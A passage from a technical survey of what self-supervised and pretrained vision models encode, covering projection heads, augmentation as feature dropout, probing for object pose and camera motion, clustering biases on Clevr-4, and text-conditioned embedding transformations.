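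Even nonlinear readouts failed on the head's output, which is strong evidence that the head had removed nearly all information about rotation. The same readouts did well on layers a few steps earlier, which are the ones engineers keep. The backbone's 67.6% is also much higher than the 43.3% in Xiao and colleagues' test. The networks and data differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if the backbone contained information about rotation that a weighted sum could not easily read.

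SimCLR's final output still showed whether an image was in colour or grey, even though training had matched colour views with grey views of the same photograph throughout. The same kind of readout could tell colour images from greyscale ones with 99.3% accuracy before the head and 97.4% after it. Chance was 80%, because one image in five was grey.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue from information theory that a good projection head filters out information that does not help minimise the contrastive loss. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, proves a geometric version. If the head's output does not change under a small rotation, the head must discard small changes along the direction in which rotation moves the backbone's representation. The theorem assumes that the backbone still responds to rotation, which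 has to be tested by experiment.

Chaudhry ran that experiment with a ResNet-18 trained by SimCLR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The spread among rotated copies of an image, measured as an average of squared distances, was about 22 times smaller after the head than before it. But the head shrank everything else too. In plain distance, rotated copies moved 4.8 times closer together and different classes 3.9 times closer, so the ratio of class distance to rotation distance rose only from 2.0 to 2.5. Probes for a downstream task also did worse after the head, falling from 52.3% to 37.6% for a linear probe and from 55.5% to 43.6% for a multilayer one. The multilayer probe's advantage nearly doubled, which Chaudhry takes as a sign that the head tangles some information instead of erasing it.

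The head can also group objects that tend to appear together, such as items of food or household furniture. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) cut objects out of their backgrounds and compared the codes of different categories. In most of the networks they tested, some layer inside the head grouped co-occurring objects better than the backbone did, but the head's final layer was usually poor at this.

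### Why augmentation does not simply produce invariance

The explanation so far is that a network becomes invariant to whatever the augmentations change, and that good augmentations change only what the later task doesn't need. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, point out that common practice does not fit this explanation. Engineers routinely shift hue and brightness, even though colour helps distinguish bird species and brightness helps indicate the time of day. Converting every image to greyscale would make a network exactly invariant to hue, but engineers don't do this because colour is useful.

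Exact invariance to some augmentations would also leave a network unable to tell photographs apart. Repeated brightening eventually turns any photograph white. If no brightening step changed the code, every photograph, whether of a mug or a dog, would have the same code as a blank white image.

Cropping can even change which object is in view. One crop of a dinner table photograph may show a fork and another only food. Aubret and colleagues ran a standard image classifier on a million pairs of crops from ImageNet and estimated that about 15% of pairs showed different things under the usual settings. A network that represented both crops in every pair identically would lose some of the identity information that invariance is supposed to protect.

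Tamkin and colleagues propose that augmentations act instead as "feature dropout", because spoiling an easy cue in some views stops the network from relying on it alone and makes it learn other cues. To test this, they overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with digits, letters or shapes, so that each image supported two tasks. They then trained a second network, called a viewmaker, to alter the images so that matching was as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. The viewmaker often scribbled over the digits until they were unreadable, but the contrastive network still learned them better than it did with standard augmentations. It scored 94.3% against 86.7% on digits and 69.3% against 58.8% on the photographs behind them. With letters, the viewmaker did better than standard augmentations on the letters but slightly worse on the photographs.

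Their mathematical model shows how this can happen. Each feature has a strength, αₖ, which is the correlation between its values in the two views. A feature with a high αₖ is easy to match, so the network learns it quickly. Once the network can match most views by that feature, the others help little and it learns them more slowly. Adding noise to the easy feature lowers its αₖ and lets the others catch up. The model is linear and far simpler than an image network, but it explains why damaging a cue need not remove it from the representation.

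Feature dropout works only if the cue still helps to match some pairs of views. This may be why SimCLR's head lost rotation and kept colour. When the program draws the two angles independently, knowing the angle of one view doesn't help to find the other. Colour remains useful because about 64% of pairs have colour in both views and jitter changes it by a limited amount. In Xiao and colleagues' settings, for example, hue moves by at most a tenth of the colour wheel in either direction, so a red flower never turns blue. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning (2023)* similarly reports that contrastive networks lost less accuracy than a network trained with labels when the test images were recoloured or turned grey, but that their representations depended more on colour.

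Geometric augmentation can also raise a network's equivariance score. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with and without small random rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then compared each layer's responses to an original image and a transformed copy.

SEIS, their scoring method, arranges a layer's grid of responses in a table with one row for each grid position and one column for each combination of image and channel (one of the layer's feature detectors). It makes a second table for the transformed images and reduces both to the main patterns, which account for 99% of the variance. A standard technique, canonical correlation analysis, then finds weighted sums of the first table that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the second. The equivariance score is the average of these correlations.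 It is high if a linear rule connects the two sets of responses, even when the transformation has moved the information to other positions. The invariance score multiplies each correlation by the similarity of the two sets of weights, so it is high only if the information has also stayed in place.

The equivariance score in the deeper layers was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it. The invariance score in the deepest layer also rose, from 0.28 to 0.41. Lin and colleagues conclude that augmentation strengthens both properties.

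The result doesn't contradict the rotation test, because these networks learned from labels, not from a contrastive loss, and the rotations never exceeded 15 degrees. A higher equivariance score also doesn't prove that the angle became easier to read. A layer that does not respond to the transformation at all gets the maximum score on both measures, as Lin and colleagues' control with unchanged images shows, so part of the rise in equivariance may reflect the rise in invariance. The gap between the two scores, a rough sign of how much information moved instead of staying in place, barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.21. Testing whether a network still encodes the angle would require training a probe to predict it.

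## Object pose in large pretrained vision models

The rotation tests so far rotated the whole image. Rotating the object itself hides some surfaces and reveals others, which none of the usual augmentations do. The closest is the mirror flip, which makes a car facing left look like one facing right. Training on augmented copies therefore puts little direct pressure on a network to discard pose. Training on category labels puts more, since every view of a mug has the same label.

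Most of the evidence comes from vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into small square patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch at every layer, usually along with one extra list that summarises the whole picture. Four families come up repeatedly:

- DINOv2, from Meta, learned from 142 million unlabelled images by producing matching outputs for different crops and recolourings of the same image.
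- DINOv3 extends the same method to 1.7 billion images and adds a step that keeps the patch lists stable during long training.
- CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions.
- MAE learned to fill in missing patches, which requires it to keep track of detail and layout.

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) point out that a caption may mention which way an object faces, so training on captions could encourage CLIP to keep information about pose.

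At least two of these families are not exactly invariant even to rotating the picture. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated letters and compared the whole-picture representations before and after. Similarity fell with the angle in all four encoders they tested, most steeply in DINOv2. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) suggests instead that DINO is less sensitive to orientation than CLIP, but it relies on example pairs of photographs for which the two models gave different results. Even if a representation changes with rotation, a simple readout may not be able to recover the angle.

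### Ranking the views of one object

Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested whether similar representations mean similar poses. They used 31 frozen models from ten families and 125 objects, ranging from toy figures to machine parts, with 162 computer-rendered views of each object in known poses. The test has three steps:

1. Crop a query picture to the object, remove the background, and keep the patch lists but not the summary list.
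2. Match each patch with the most similar patch in every rendered view of the same object, drop the weak matches, and average the rest.
3. Rank the views by this average and compare the top five with the query's true pose.

The query is either another rendered view or one of about 20,000 real photographs. A retrieved view earns a credit of 1 − d/180, where d is the angle in degrees between its pose and the query's. For symmetrical objects, poses that look the same count as the same. The score is

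Σ creditᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 5,

divided by the same sum for the best possible ranking. Five views that were all 90 degrees off would still score a little over 0.5, so middling scores are less impressive than they look.

The table gives scores at each model's last layer for seven of the ten families. The scores include a smoothing step that adjusts each view's score towards those of views in neighbouring poses, which adds only 1 or 2% on average.

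| Family | Training | Rendered views | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | matching altered copies | 0.932 | 0.736 |
| MAE | filling in patches | 0.925 | 0.713 |
| DINOv3 | matching altered copies | 0.912 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | captions | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| BEiT | filling in patches | 0.867 | 0.577 |
| Supervised ViT | category labels | 0.841 | 0.571 |
| DeiT III | category labels | 0.879 | 0.524 |

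Every model family did well on rendered views, but photographs were much harder. Before smoothing, 44% of the top five views for a photograph were more than 90 degrees off, compared with 8% for a rendered query. The two families trained on category labels did worst on photographs, but BEiT, which was trained without labels, did hardly better. The families also differ in how much data they were trained on, so the table can't isolate the effect of labels.

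Model size mattered little. At their best layers, DINOv3-Small (21 million parameters) scored 0.777 on photographs and DINOv2-Giant (1.1 billion) scored 0.771, a statistical tie. The ranking of models varied by object. A large MAE model ranked only about thirteenth on average but was the best model for 30 of the 125 objects in photographs.

Using patches instead of the summary list seems to matter. *CNOS* (2023), a system that finds objects in photographs by comparing them with rendered views, also tried to get the pose from DINOv2's summary list. The views it retrieved showed the right object in the wrong pose. The object's identity can't explain this error, because it is the same in every view. Either the summary list contains little about pose, or something else, such as lighting or occlusion, outweighs pose.

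### Reading angles with a probe

Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether a linear probe could read angles directly. In the main experiment, the probe estimated the average bend of each of the five fingers in photographs of hands. It averaged a frozen model's patch lists into one list and took weighted sums of that list, using about 6,000 weights fitted on 6,400 images. On 1,600 other images, the lowest average error was 6.1°, using SigLIP 2, a model trained partly on captions. The best prompted text answer was off by 20.0° and came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, given three worked examples.

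Those two figures come from different models, but a probe on Qwen's own internal representation was off by only 7.3°. After light fine-tuning on 2,000 images, Qwen's text answers were off by 7.5°. The representation therefore already contained the angles, but the model had not learned to give them in its text answers.

An error of 6.1° is less precise than it sounds, because fingers bend through a limited range. Four of the five targets had standard deviations of 13° to 16°, and the thumb's was 5°. If the angles roughly follow a bell curve, guessing each finger's average would give a mean error of about 10°. The probe did clearly better than that, with an R² of 0.56, but the prompted text answers did worse.

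Other studies have also found that models can represent pose but fail to report it. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) used a probe to read the rotation of pictures and pasted-in objects from four question-answering models. The probe's average error was below 3°, while the models' text answers failed. The test was easy because the probe had trained on the same picture at neighbouring angles. Qiu and colleagues asked six models whether one picture was a rotated copy of another, a task on which guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% on photographs but only 76% on handwritten characters from 50 scripts, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 93% and 77%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results show why a wrong text answer is poor evidence that the representation lacks pose.

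For head pose, Shkolnikov trained the probe on 16 people and tested it on 4 others. With DINOv3, R² was 0.95 for nodding, 0.71 for turning left or right, and 0.17 for tilting towards a shoulder. Much of the error for tilt came from averaging over all the patches when the face filled only part of the picture. A readout that learned how to weight the patches raised DINOv2's score for tilt from 0.05 to 0.78, but this result is inflated because Shkolnikov used the test images to decide when to stop training. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) similarly found that a nearby bicycle's orientation was easy to read when the probe used only the patches that covered the bicycle.

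On video frames of 21 household objects, the models all reached an R² of about 0.70 for rotation, with no significant differences between them. They did differ on the hand photographs, where two networks trained only on ImageNet's category labels scored 0.38 and 0.41, about 0.15 below the best group. Shkolnikov attributes the gap to the training objective. But some of it is probably due to data, because the best models were also trained on far more pictures, and training one of the two label-only networks on a larger labelled collection raised its score from 0.41 to 0.46.

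### Camera motion and the adapter

Walking round an object changes its appearance in much the same way as turning it, so camera motion is a related test. Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, encoded frames from a camera moving through rooms in which nothing else moved. Let z₁ and z₂ be the representations of two frames, and let ΔP be six numbers that describe the motion between them, three for the change of place and three for the rotation. The question was whether a single table of weights W could satisfy

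ΔP ≈ W(z₂ − z₁)

wherever in the room the camera was. No model came close. DINOv2's R² was −0.28, worse than always guessing the average, and V-JEPA, a model trained on video, managed 0.09.

The researchers then passed each representation through a small trained network, φ, before subtracting:

ΔP ≈ W(φ(z₂) − φ(z₁)).

This adapter receives one frame at a time, so it can't compare the two frames. It can only transform the representation so that equal movements produce equal displacements. With it, DINOv2's R² rose to about 0.65, averaged over three rooms. With an adapter trained on raw pixels, R² stayed well below zero, so the adapter alone does not explain the improvement. DINOv2's representation therefore contained information about camera motion that a linear probe could not read.

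Those three rooms were favourable cases. Across 707 rooms from the same collection, R² with DINOv2 was above zero in 31% and above 0.3 in 3%. In a collection with denser filming and more accurately recorded camera positions, the figures were 80% and 50%. Across 3,328 adapter settings, rotation was usually recoverable but the distance travelled usually was not. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to depth. A step sideways shifts nearby furniture more than the far wall, whereas rotating the camera shifts both by the same amount.

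### Which layer carries pose

In PoseBench, Yeasmin and colleagues tested features from four depths in each model. With rendered queries, 22 of the 31 models did best about 45% of the way through, and the last layer was almost never the best. With photographs, 18 models did best at 70% depth or at the last layer. They suggest that the middle of the network represents pose most precisely, while deeper layers are less affected by changes in lighting and background.

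The mental-rotation study found a larger loss towards the final layers. Mason and colleagues used a task that psychologists devised for people, in which two pictures show either the same block figure from different angles or the figure and its mirror image. They averaged the patch lists at every layer of each model and trained a small network to tell the two cases apart, using 20,000 pairs for each version of the task. When the camera stayed at the same height, every model in the DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and label-trained ViT families managed the task at some layer. Most did best in the middle layers and worse in the final ones. The label-trained models were the weakest overall. When the viewpoint could change freely, only the largest DINOv3 model showed any ability at the task, around its eighteenth layer.

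A model could succeed at this task without encoding pose, because a code that ignored rotation but registered mirroring would solve it perfectly. Success therefore rules out a code that holds only the object's category, but it doesn't show that the angle can be read from the code. A plot in the same study is better evidence that it can. As a block figure turned through a full circle, its codes at layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models formed a smooth ring in order of angle, but its codes at layer 3 did not.

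In Mason and colleagues' tests, MAE failed the mental-rotation task at every layer, even though it nearly matched DINOv2 in PoseBench. The readout may explain the difference, since PoseBench matched patches one by one and Mason and colleagues averaged them.

The pattern varies by attribute. On Shkolnikov's hand photographs, DINOv2's R² rose from 0.11 at layer 4 to 0.52 at layer 20, and was still 0.51 at layer 23, the last tested. The sharp losses came in the language layers of question-answering models. In Gemma 3, R² fell from 0.51 at the first language layer to 0.18 at the last.

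### Whether different objects in the same pose lie together

Grouping by pose requires more than this, because the representations of a car and a van that both face left must share something that the representation of a car facing right lacks. PoseBench, which compares each query only with views of the same object, can't test for this. The robot code that put arm length in a different place for each class would get a perfect score on such a test, even though it fails across classes. Gopinath and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each set of pictures, so their result doesn't answer the question. Shkolnikov's result for household objects doesn't either, because it includes no test on objects that the probe wasn't trained on. If a bottle always stands upright in the videos, recognising it is enough to infer part of its rotation.

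The head-pose result does bear on this, because the probe was tested on four people it hadn't been trained on. Nodding must therefore change the representation in roughly the same direction for different heads. The moving camera gives weaker evidence. An adapter trained on 200 rooms achieved an R² above zero in about half of 31 new rooms, up from 18% when trained on five.

Cars, like heads, all have the same layout. *Multi-View Unsupervised Image Generation with Cross Attention Guidance* (2023) used DINOv2's patch lists to group photographs of different cars by pose. It centred and rescaled each car, reduced each patch list to three numbers, and compared the resulting maps. This works because a patch list mostly encodes which part of the object the patch shows. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced the model, reports that the lists match corresponding parts across changes of pose and style, and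 even across different objects. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, found that DINOv3's patch lists were the most stable of seven models' when the viewpoint changed by up to 90 degrees. A headlight therefore gets a similar code whichever way the car faces, and the arrangement of these close-to-invariant codes in the picture gives the pose. The same may be true of birds. *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery* (2023) notes that k-means on features from the original DINO grouped bird photographs roughly by pose or background instead of species.

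Objects with no parts in common are a harder case. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) work out what a representation needs for linear readouts trained on some combinations of attributes to work reliably on all the others. They prove that, when each attribute has two values, the representation must be a sum of separate components, such as one for the object and one for its pose, which vary at right angles to each other. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models had this structure only partly, and those with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

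Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested directly whether different scenes share a code for viewing direction. Each rendered scene held two spheres on a chequered floor. The camera moved round them, but the centres of the spheres stayed at the same pixels, so their position gave nothing away. For each view, Ding took the difference between the two spheres' representations, subtracted its average along the camera's path, and fitted

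h(α) ≈ W · (cos α, sin α),

where α is the viewing direction and W is the same for every scene. If the fit is good, the codes for all scenes move round the same flat plane as the camera circles. In eight frozen models, including DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and several image generators, this shared plane accounted for 41% to 87% of the variance in new scenes. In one of the generators, a plane fitted to spheres kept more than half of its explanatory power on cylinders and cubes, compared with planes fitted to those shapes themselves. Ding cautions that a shared plane doesn't prove that a model represents an abstract angle, since shadows or other cues that change in the same way in every scene would also produce one.

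With scanned household objects, the shared plane disappeared in all eight models. Each pair of objects still had its own plane, and a readout fitted to that pair could recover the direction to within a few degrees. Direction was therefore still linearly readable, but the models coded it differently for different objects. This was a severe test, because Ding measured direction relative to the line between the two objects and turned each object at random, so the same direction could show the front of one kettle and the side of another. The shared plane may have been missing more because the objects had no common front than because of the models themselves.

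## Clustering the same images by shape, texture, colour or count

Colour and number are simpler to compare across objects than viewing direction, because red means the same for a teapot as for a cube. Vaze and colleagues used attributes like these in Clevr-4, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with four unrelated sets of labels. Grouping the scenes by colour is nearly the same task as grouping robots by their arms, because the system has to ignore what the objects are and sort by something else.

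### Four unrelated groupings

Each scene contains one to ten objects, all with the same shape, texture and colour. These three attributes and the number of objects each have ten possible values. The shapes include cubes, gears and teapots, and the textures include metal, brick and a chessboard pattern. The rendering program picks the four values independently, so knowing that a scene contains teapots tells you almost nothing about their colour or number. Each object also has a random size, position and orientation, which are not used to group the images.

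Shape is the attribute closest to identity, but Vaze and colleagues treat all four groupings as equally valid. They measure clustering accuracy, for which chance is nominally 10%. Because the scoring method pairs groups with categories based on the resulting groups, a random grouping of several thousand images gets about 11%.

### K-means on ten pretrained models

The table gives Vaze and colleagues' 2023 results for k-means on the frozen representations of ten models.

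| Model | Training | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | matching altered copies | 13.1% | 65.5% | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| MoCo v2 | matching altered copies | 13.0% | 77.5% | 12.3% | 18.8% |
| DINO | matching altered copies | 16.0% | 86.2% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| iBOT | matching copies, filling in patch codes | 14.4% | 85.9% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| DINOv2 | matching copies, filling in patch codes | 11.6% | 98.1% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
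| CLIP | captions | 12.4% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-50 | category labels | 13.2% | 76.8% | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | category labels | 13.4% | 83.5% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | category labels | 11.8% | 96.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| MAE | filling in patches | 15.1% | 13.5% | 64.7% | 13.9% |

Nine of the ten models grouped the images by shape, and DINOv2 did so almost perfectly. On colour, DINOv2 did no better than chance. MAE was the exception, scoring 64.7% on colour and 13.5% on shape. No model did well on texture or count.

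Vaze and colleagues call these preferences biases, and contrast the shape bias with Robert Geirhos and colleagues' finding that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. But that finding came from a test of labelling, in which networks labelled pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. K-means groups images by whichever attribute spreads their codes furthest apart, even if the network would not use that attribute to label them.

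MAE may differ because it is trained to predict the pixel values of missing patches, and getting an object's colour wrong makes every pixel on it wrong. Colour jitter trains networks that match altered copies of an image to rely less on colour. Training on category labels does little to strengthen colour encoding, because many kinds of object come in several colours.

Vaze and colleagues did not test this explanation. DINO, iBOT and MAE share an architecture and a training dataset, so neither can explain why their results differ, but their training methods differ in more than one way. Like MAE, iBOT fills in missing patches, but it predicts codes for them instead of pixels, and like DINO, it also matches altered copies of an image. It scored 85.9% on shape, so hiding patches is not enough to produce a colour bias.

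A separate experiment shows that augmentation can make a network worse at grouping images by an attribute. Vaze and colleagues trained networks on Clevr-4 itself, with labels for half the colours. The resulting groups matched colour with 84.5% accuracy when training used light cropping and flipping, but only 26.1% when it used colour jitter. In a similar test on count, blanking out parts of the images lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 46.6%. Jitter may therefore contribute to DINOv2's shape bias, but is unlikely to be the only cause, since models trained on captions and category labels also grouped the scenes by shape.

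Two other models trained on pictures and text also cluster images much better by shape than by colour. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, report k-means scores on shape of 85.7% for BLIP-2 and 88.2% for SigLIP, against 11.9% and 11.6% on colour.

### One grouping cannot match four

Vaze and colleagues point out that no representation could have done well on all four attributes, because k-means returns only one grouping of the images and the four correct groupings are independent of each other.

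Each of the ten groups is paired with one shape and one colour, for example group 1 with cubes and red. A red cube in group 1 is correct for both attributes, but a red teapot can go in either the group for red or the group for teapots, not both. Only one scene in ten has a shape and a colour that belong to the same group, so the two accuracies can add up to at most 110%. DINOv2 scored 98.1% on shape, so it could score at most about 12% on colour, regardless of what its representation contained.

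The best group for a scene is the one that matches the most of its four attribute values. When the values are chosen at random, the best group matches one value in 50.4% of scenes, two in 45.9%, three in 3.6% and all four in 0.1%. That is an average of 1.53 matches per scene, so the four accuracies can average at most 38%. DINOv2 averaged 33.5%, slightly more than the 32.5% that a perfect grouping by shape would average with 10% accuracy on each of the other three attributes.

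*Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues, 2026) gives two different averages for k-means on unmodified CLIP representations, 48.8% and 32.2%. The second is more plausible, because the first is above the limit for a single grouping.

Letting the algorithm form more groups creates a different problem, because a large number of groups can raise the score even if they reflect none of the attributes. In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a recent model for pictures and text, with a clustering algorithm that chooses its own number of groups. They scored it by V-measure, which is higher when each group contains only one category and each category stays in one group. Without being told which attribute to use, the model averaged 35.9 out of 100 over the four groupings. But putting every image in its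 own group would average about 40, so this score is no evidence that the representation was organised by several attributes at once.

The axis code in the robot argument has the same limit. Even if a system codes a robot's class and arm length along separate directions, k-means returns only one grouping. The relative scale of the two directions decides which one, as when multiplying the class number by ten switched the split from arms to class. Separate axes make it possible to group robots by arm length, but something outside the representation, such as labelled examples or an instruction in words, has to select the arm axis.

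Another way to select an attribute is to remove the ones that dominate. Vaze and colleagues found the directions along which MAE's representations varied most, deleted the top three and ran k-means again. Accuracy on shape rose almost sevenfold from 13.5%. MAE had therefore encoded shape in a form that k-means could use, but the variation along the three deleted directions had outweighed it. The effect was weaker in DINOv2.

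### Readable but outweighed

Linear probes test more directly whether CLIP represents colour. Wang and colleagues ran k-means on CLIP's representations of about 10,500 Clevr-4 scenes and got 73.2% on shape and 12.2% on colour, close to the 2023 results. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the scenes, and these scored about 99% on both when tested on the rest. The representations therefore contained colour in a form that a linear probe could easily read, but colour had little effect on the distances between scenes.

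Fioresi and colleagues measured that effect by comparing CLIP representations of scenes on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in exactly the same direction. The average similarity was 0.76 for scenes of the same colour and 0.72 for scenes of different colours. A pair of scenes that shared a colour had more similar representations than a pair that did not about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. For count, the figure was only 58%.

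Being outweighed is a practical disadvantage when labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's representations with one, five or ten labelled scenes per class. The last row of the table gives the results of the larger probes.

| Labelled scenes per class | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 57.3% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 70.0% |
| about 100 | 99.0% | 98.8% |

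With one example of each colour, the classifier relies almost entirely on overall similarity, which mostly reflects shape. With more examples, it learns which directions in the embedding space to ignore. A user can therefore sort images by colour with frozen CLIP, but this takes more labels than sorting by shape. The probes tested only colour and shape, so they don't show whether texture and count can be read from the embeddings equally well.

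A larger model can make an attribute easier to read while giving it less weight in the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues compared small and large versions of DINOv3 on their cartoon scenes. From the small version to the large one, the average R² for reading the figures' positions rose from 0.855 to 0.914, but the share of the representation's variance that the positions accounted for fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

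An attribute's weight also does not measure how well a network has learned it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that had to compute an easy feature and a harder one. The easy feature took up more of the variance in the representation, and training the network fully on the hard feature first only narrowed the gap. *Representation biases* (2025) attributes the gap partly to the many different ways a network can compute a nonlinear feature, which spread the feature's variance over more directions.

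These experiments show how an attribute can be learned and still be outweighed, but they don't explain the shape bias. On this account alone, colour should have dominated, because it is presumably easier to compute from pixels than shape is. The networks in these experiments were also trained to report both features, whereas DINOv2 was never trained to report an object's colour.

### Labels for half the classes

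Vaze and colleagues built Clevr-4 mainly to test category discovery, in which a system gets labels for some categories and has to sort the remaining images into those categories or new ones. For each attribute, they chose five of the ten values and labelled half of the images with those values. For example, the system might see labelled scenes with one to five objects and have to infer from the labels that it should group the other scenes by number too.

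Vaze and colleagues used SimGCD, which trains a network in two ways at once. A contrastive loss pulls together the representations of altered copies of the same image, and of labelled images from the same class. A classifier with ten outputs learns from the labels where they exist, and otherwise from its own predictions for another altered copy of the image. They ran the method from three different starting networks.

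| Starting network | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no pretraining | 58.1% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 67.6% |
| MAE | 54.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 53.0% |
| DINOv2 | 76.5% | 99.9% | 87.4% | 51.3% |

Vaze and colleagues retrained only the last block of layers in DINOv2 and MAE. When they started from DINOv2, accuracy on colour reached 87.4%, compared with 11.6% for k-means on the frozen model. The unchanged earlier layers must therefore have passed on enough information about colour to separate most of the scenes.

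Labels helped much less when k-means was run on a fixed representation. Vaze and colleagues tried a version that keeps every labelled image in its correct group throughout. It improved some of the groupings but did not overcome the models' biases. It still gives every direction its original weight when measuring distance, whereas a linear probe or further training can change those weights.

Even after training with labels, DINOv2 scored 9.3 points lower than the small network on colour and 16.3 points lower on count. The small network, a ResNet-18, was trained only on Clevr-4 images, while DINOv2 had been pretrained on 142 million images. Vaze and colleagues conclude that biases from pretraining carry over to the final model and can be hard to overcome. MAE's result on colour, the best of the three, fits this conclusion.

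Other results in the same table fit that explanation less well. DINOv2 was at chance on texture under k-means, yet after training it scored 18 points higher than the small network. MAE rose from 13.5% to 99.7% on shape. The comparison was also uneven, because training adjusted all of the small network's layers but only the last block of the pretrained models. Some of DINOv2's deficit may come from that restriction rather than from a bias that training failed to remove.

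Later work with CLIP also suggests that a pretraining bias need not last. *GET* (2024) reports that category discovery starting from CLIP scores close to 99% on shape, colour and count, although k-means on frozen CLIP scored only 12.3% on colour and 17.9% on count. Scores were lower on texture, where SimGCD averaged 83.1% when started from CLIP and GET, a method that adds information from text, averaged 90.0%.

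Other systems have done less well on count. In *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026), groupings made with the help of vision-language models matched the true groupings least closely on count. Agreement was 0.30 for count and 0.86 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With Vaze and colleagues' small network, SimGCD sorted scenes with one to five objects, the numbers that had labels, with 95.7% accuracy, but scenes with six to ten, which had none, with 53.9%. When Vaze and colleagues plotted the network's representations, the scenes lay along a curve in order of number, even past five, so the network had extended the attribute beyond its labels. But a smooth progression from six objects to ten has no obvious gaps where a method could divide it into groups.

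## Grouping images by an attribute named in words

A user who wants to group images by something other than shape has to tell the system which attribute to use. In Clevr-4, labels for half the classes specified the attribute, but naming it is less work. A conditional embedding represents an image according to a stated attribute, such as "colour" or "camera angle", so that images that match on that attribute are close together.

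Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) name conditional similarity networks as an early example in *CLAY*. Andreas Veit, Serge Belongie and Theofanis Karaletsos introduced these networks in 2017. The networks use a mask for each attribute, which selects some of the numbers in the embedding and suppresses others. A mask suits a disentangled code, in which colour has its own units. If the code instead mixes size s and colour c as (s + c, s − c), no mask can isolate size, but a weighted sum of the two numbers can. Later methods therefore allow weighted sums.

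### A linear map chosen by a word

Fioresi and colleagues transform frozen CLIP embeddings with

v′ = Wv + b,

where v is an image's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, W is a 768 × 768 table of weights, and b is a list of 768 offsets. Mathematicians call this an affine map. A small network produces W and b from CLIP's embedding of the attribute's name. "Colour" and "camera angle" therefore give different maps, but each map is the same for every image.

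To train the small network, the program picks an attribute, transforms a batch of embeddings and applies a contrastive loss. The loss pulls each transformed embedding towards the original embeddings of images with the same label for that attribute and pushes it away from the others. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, pulls each transformed embedding towards CLIP's embedding of the label, such as "red". Because the targets are original embeddings, a user can search an existing collection by transforming only the query image's embedding. For clustering, the program transforms every image's embedding and runs k-means.

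The table gives clustering accuracy on Clevr-4.

| Method | Colour | Count | Shape | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 13.1% | 13.1% | 89.2% | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Projection onto label words | 80.2% | 35.6% | 97.3% | 28.0% | 60.3% |
| Multi-Sub | 84.7% | 63.3% | 74.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Trained affine map | 72.1% | 59.0% | 87.6% | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The trained map gained about 41 points, measured from 32.3% rather than the implausible 48.8% in the paper's main comparison. All of the gain came from colour, count and texture.

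The projection in the second row needs no training. It encodes the names of the ten classes with CLIP's text encoder and moves each image embedding to the nearest point in the space that the ten encoded names span. It beat the trained map on colour and shape but did much worse on count and texture. Multi-Sub, an earlier method, did nearly as well as the trained map on average, but it has to train again for each attribute a user names. That took over four hours for about 5,000 images, compared with 0.64 seconds for the affine map.

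The map's weaker result on colour may be partly due to k-means, which can merge two similar colours and split another in half. When Fioresi and colleagues used the same map for retrieval, it scored 93.4% mean average precision on colour. A score of 100% would mean that every matching image ranked above every image that didn't match.

The user's choice of words is more limited than it appears, because Fioresi and colleagues tested only attributes that were included in training. They trained one network on 19 attributes with 187 classes, including all four Clevr-4 attributes and all their values, so only the test scenes were new. In a stricter test, they left one colour out of training and then searched for images of that colour. Average precision was 22.9% with unchanged CLIP, 58.0% with a map trained without that colour, and 93.9% with a map trained with it. When the colour was left out,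 the result was 92% for green but only 33% for blue and for cyan, which are easy to confuse.

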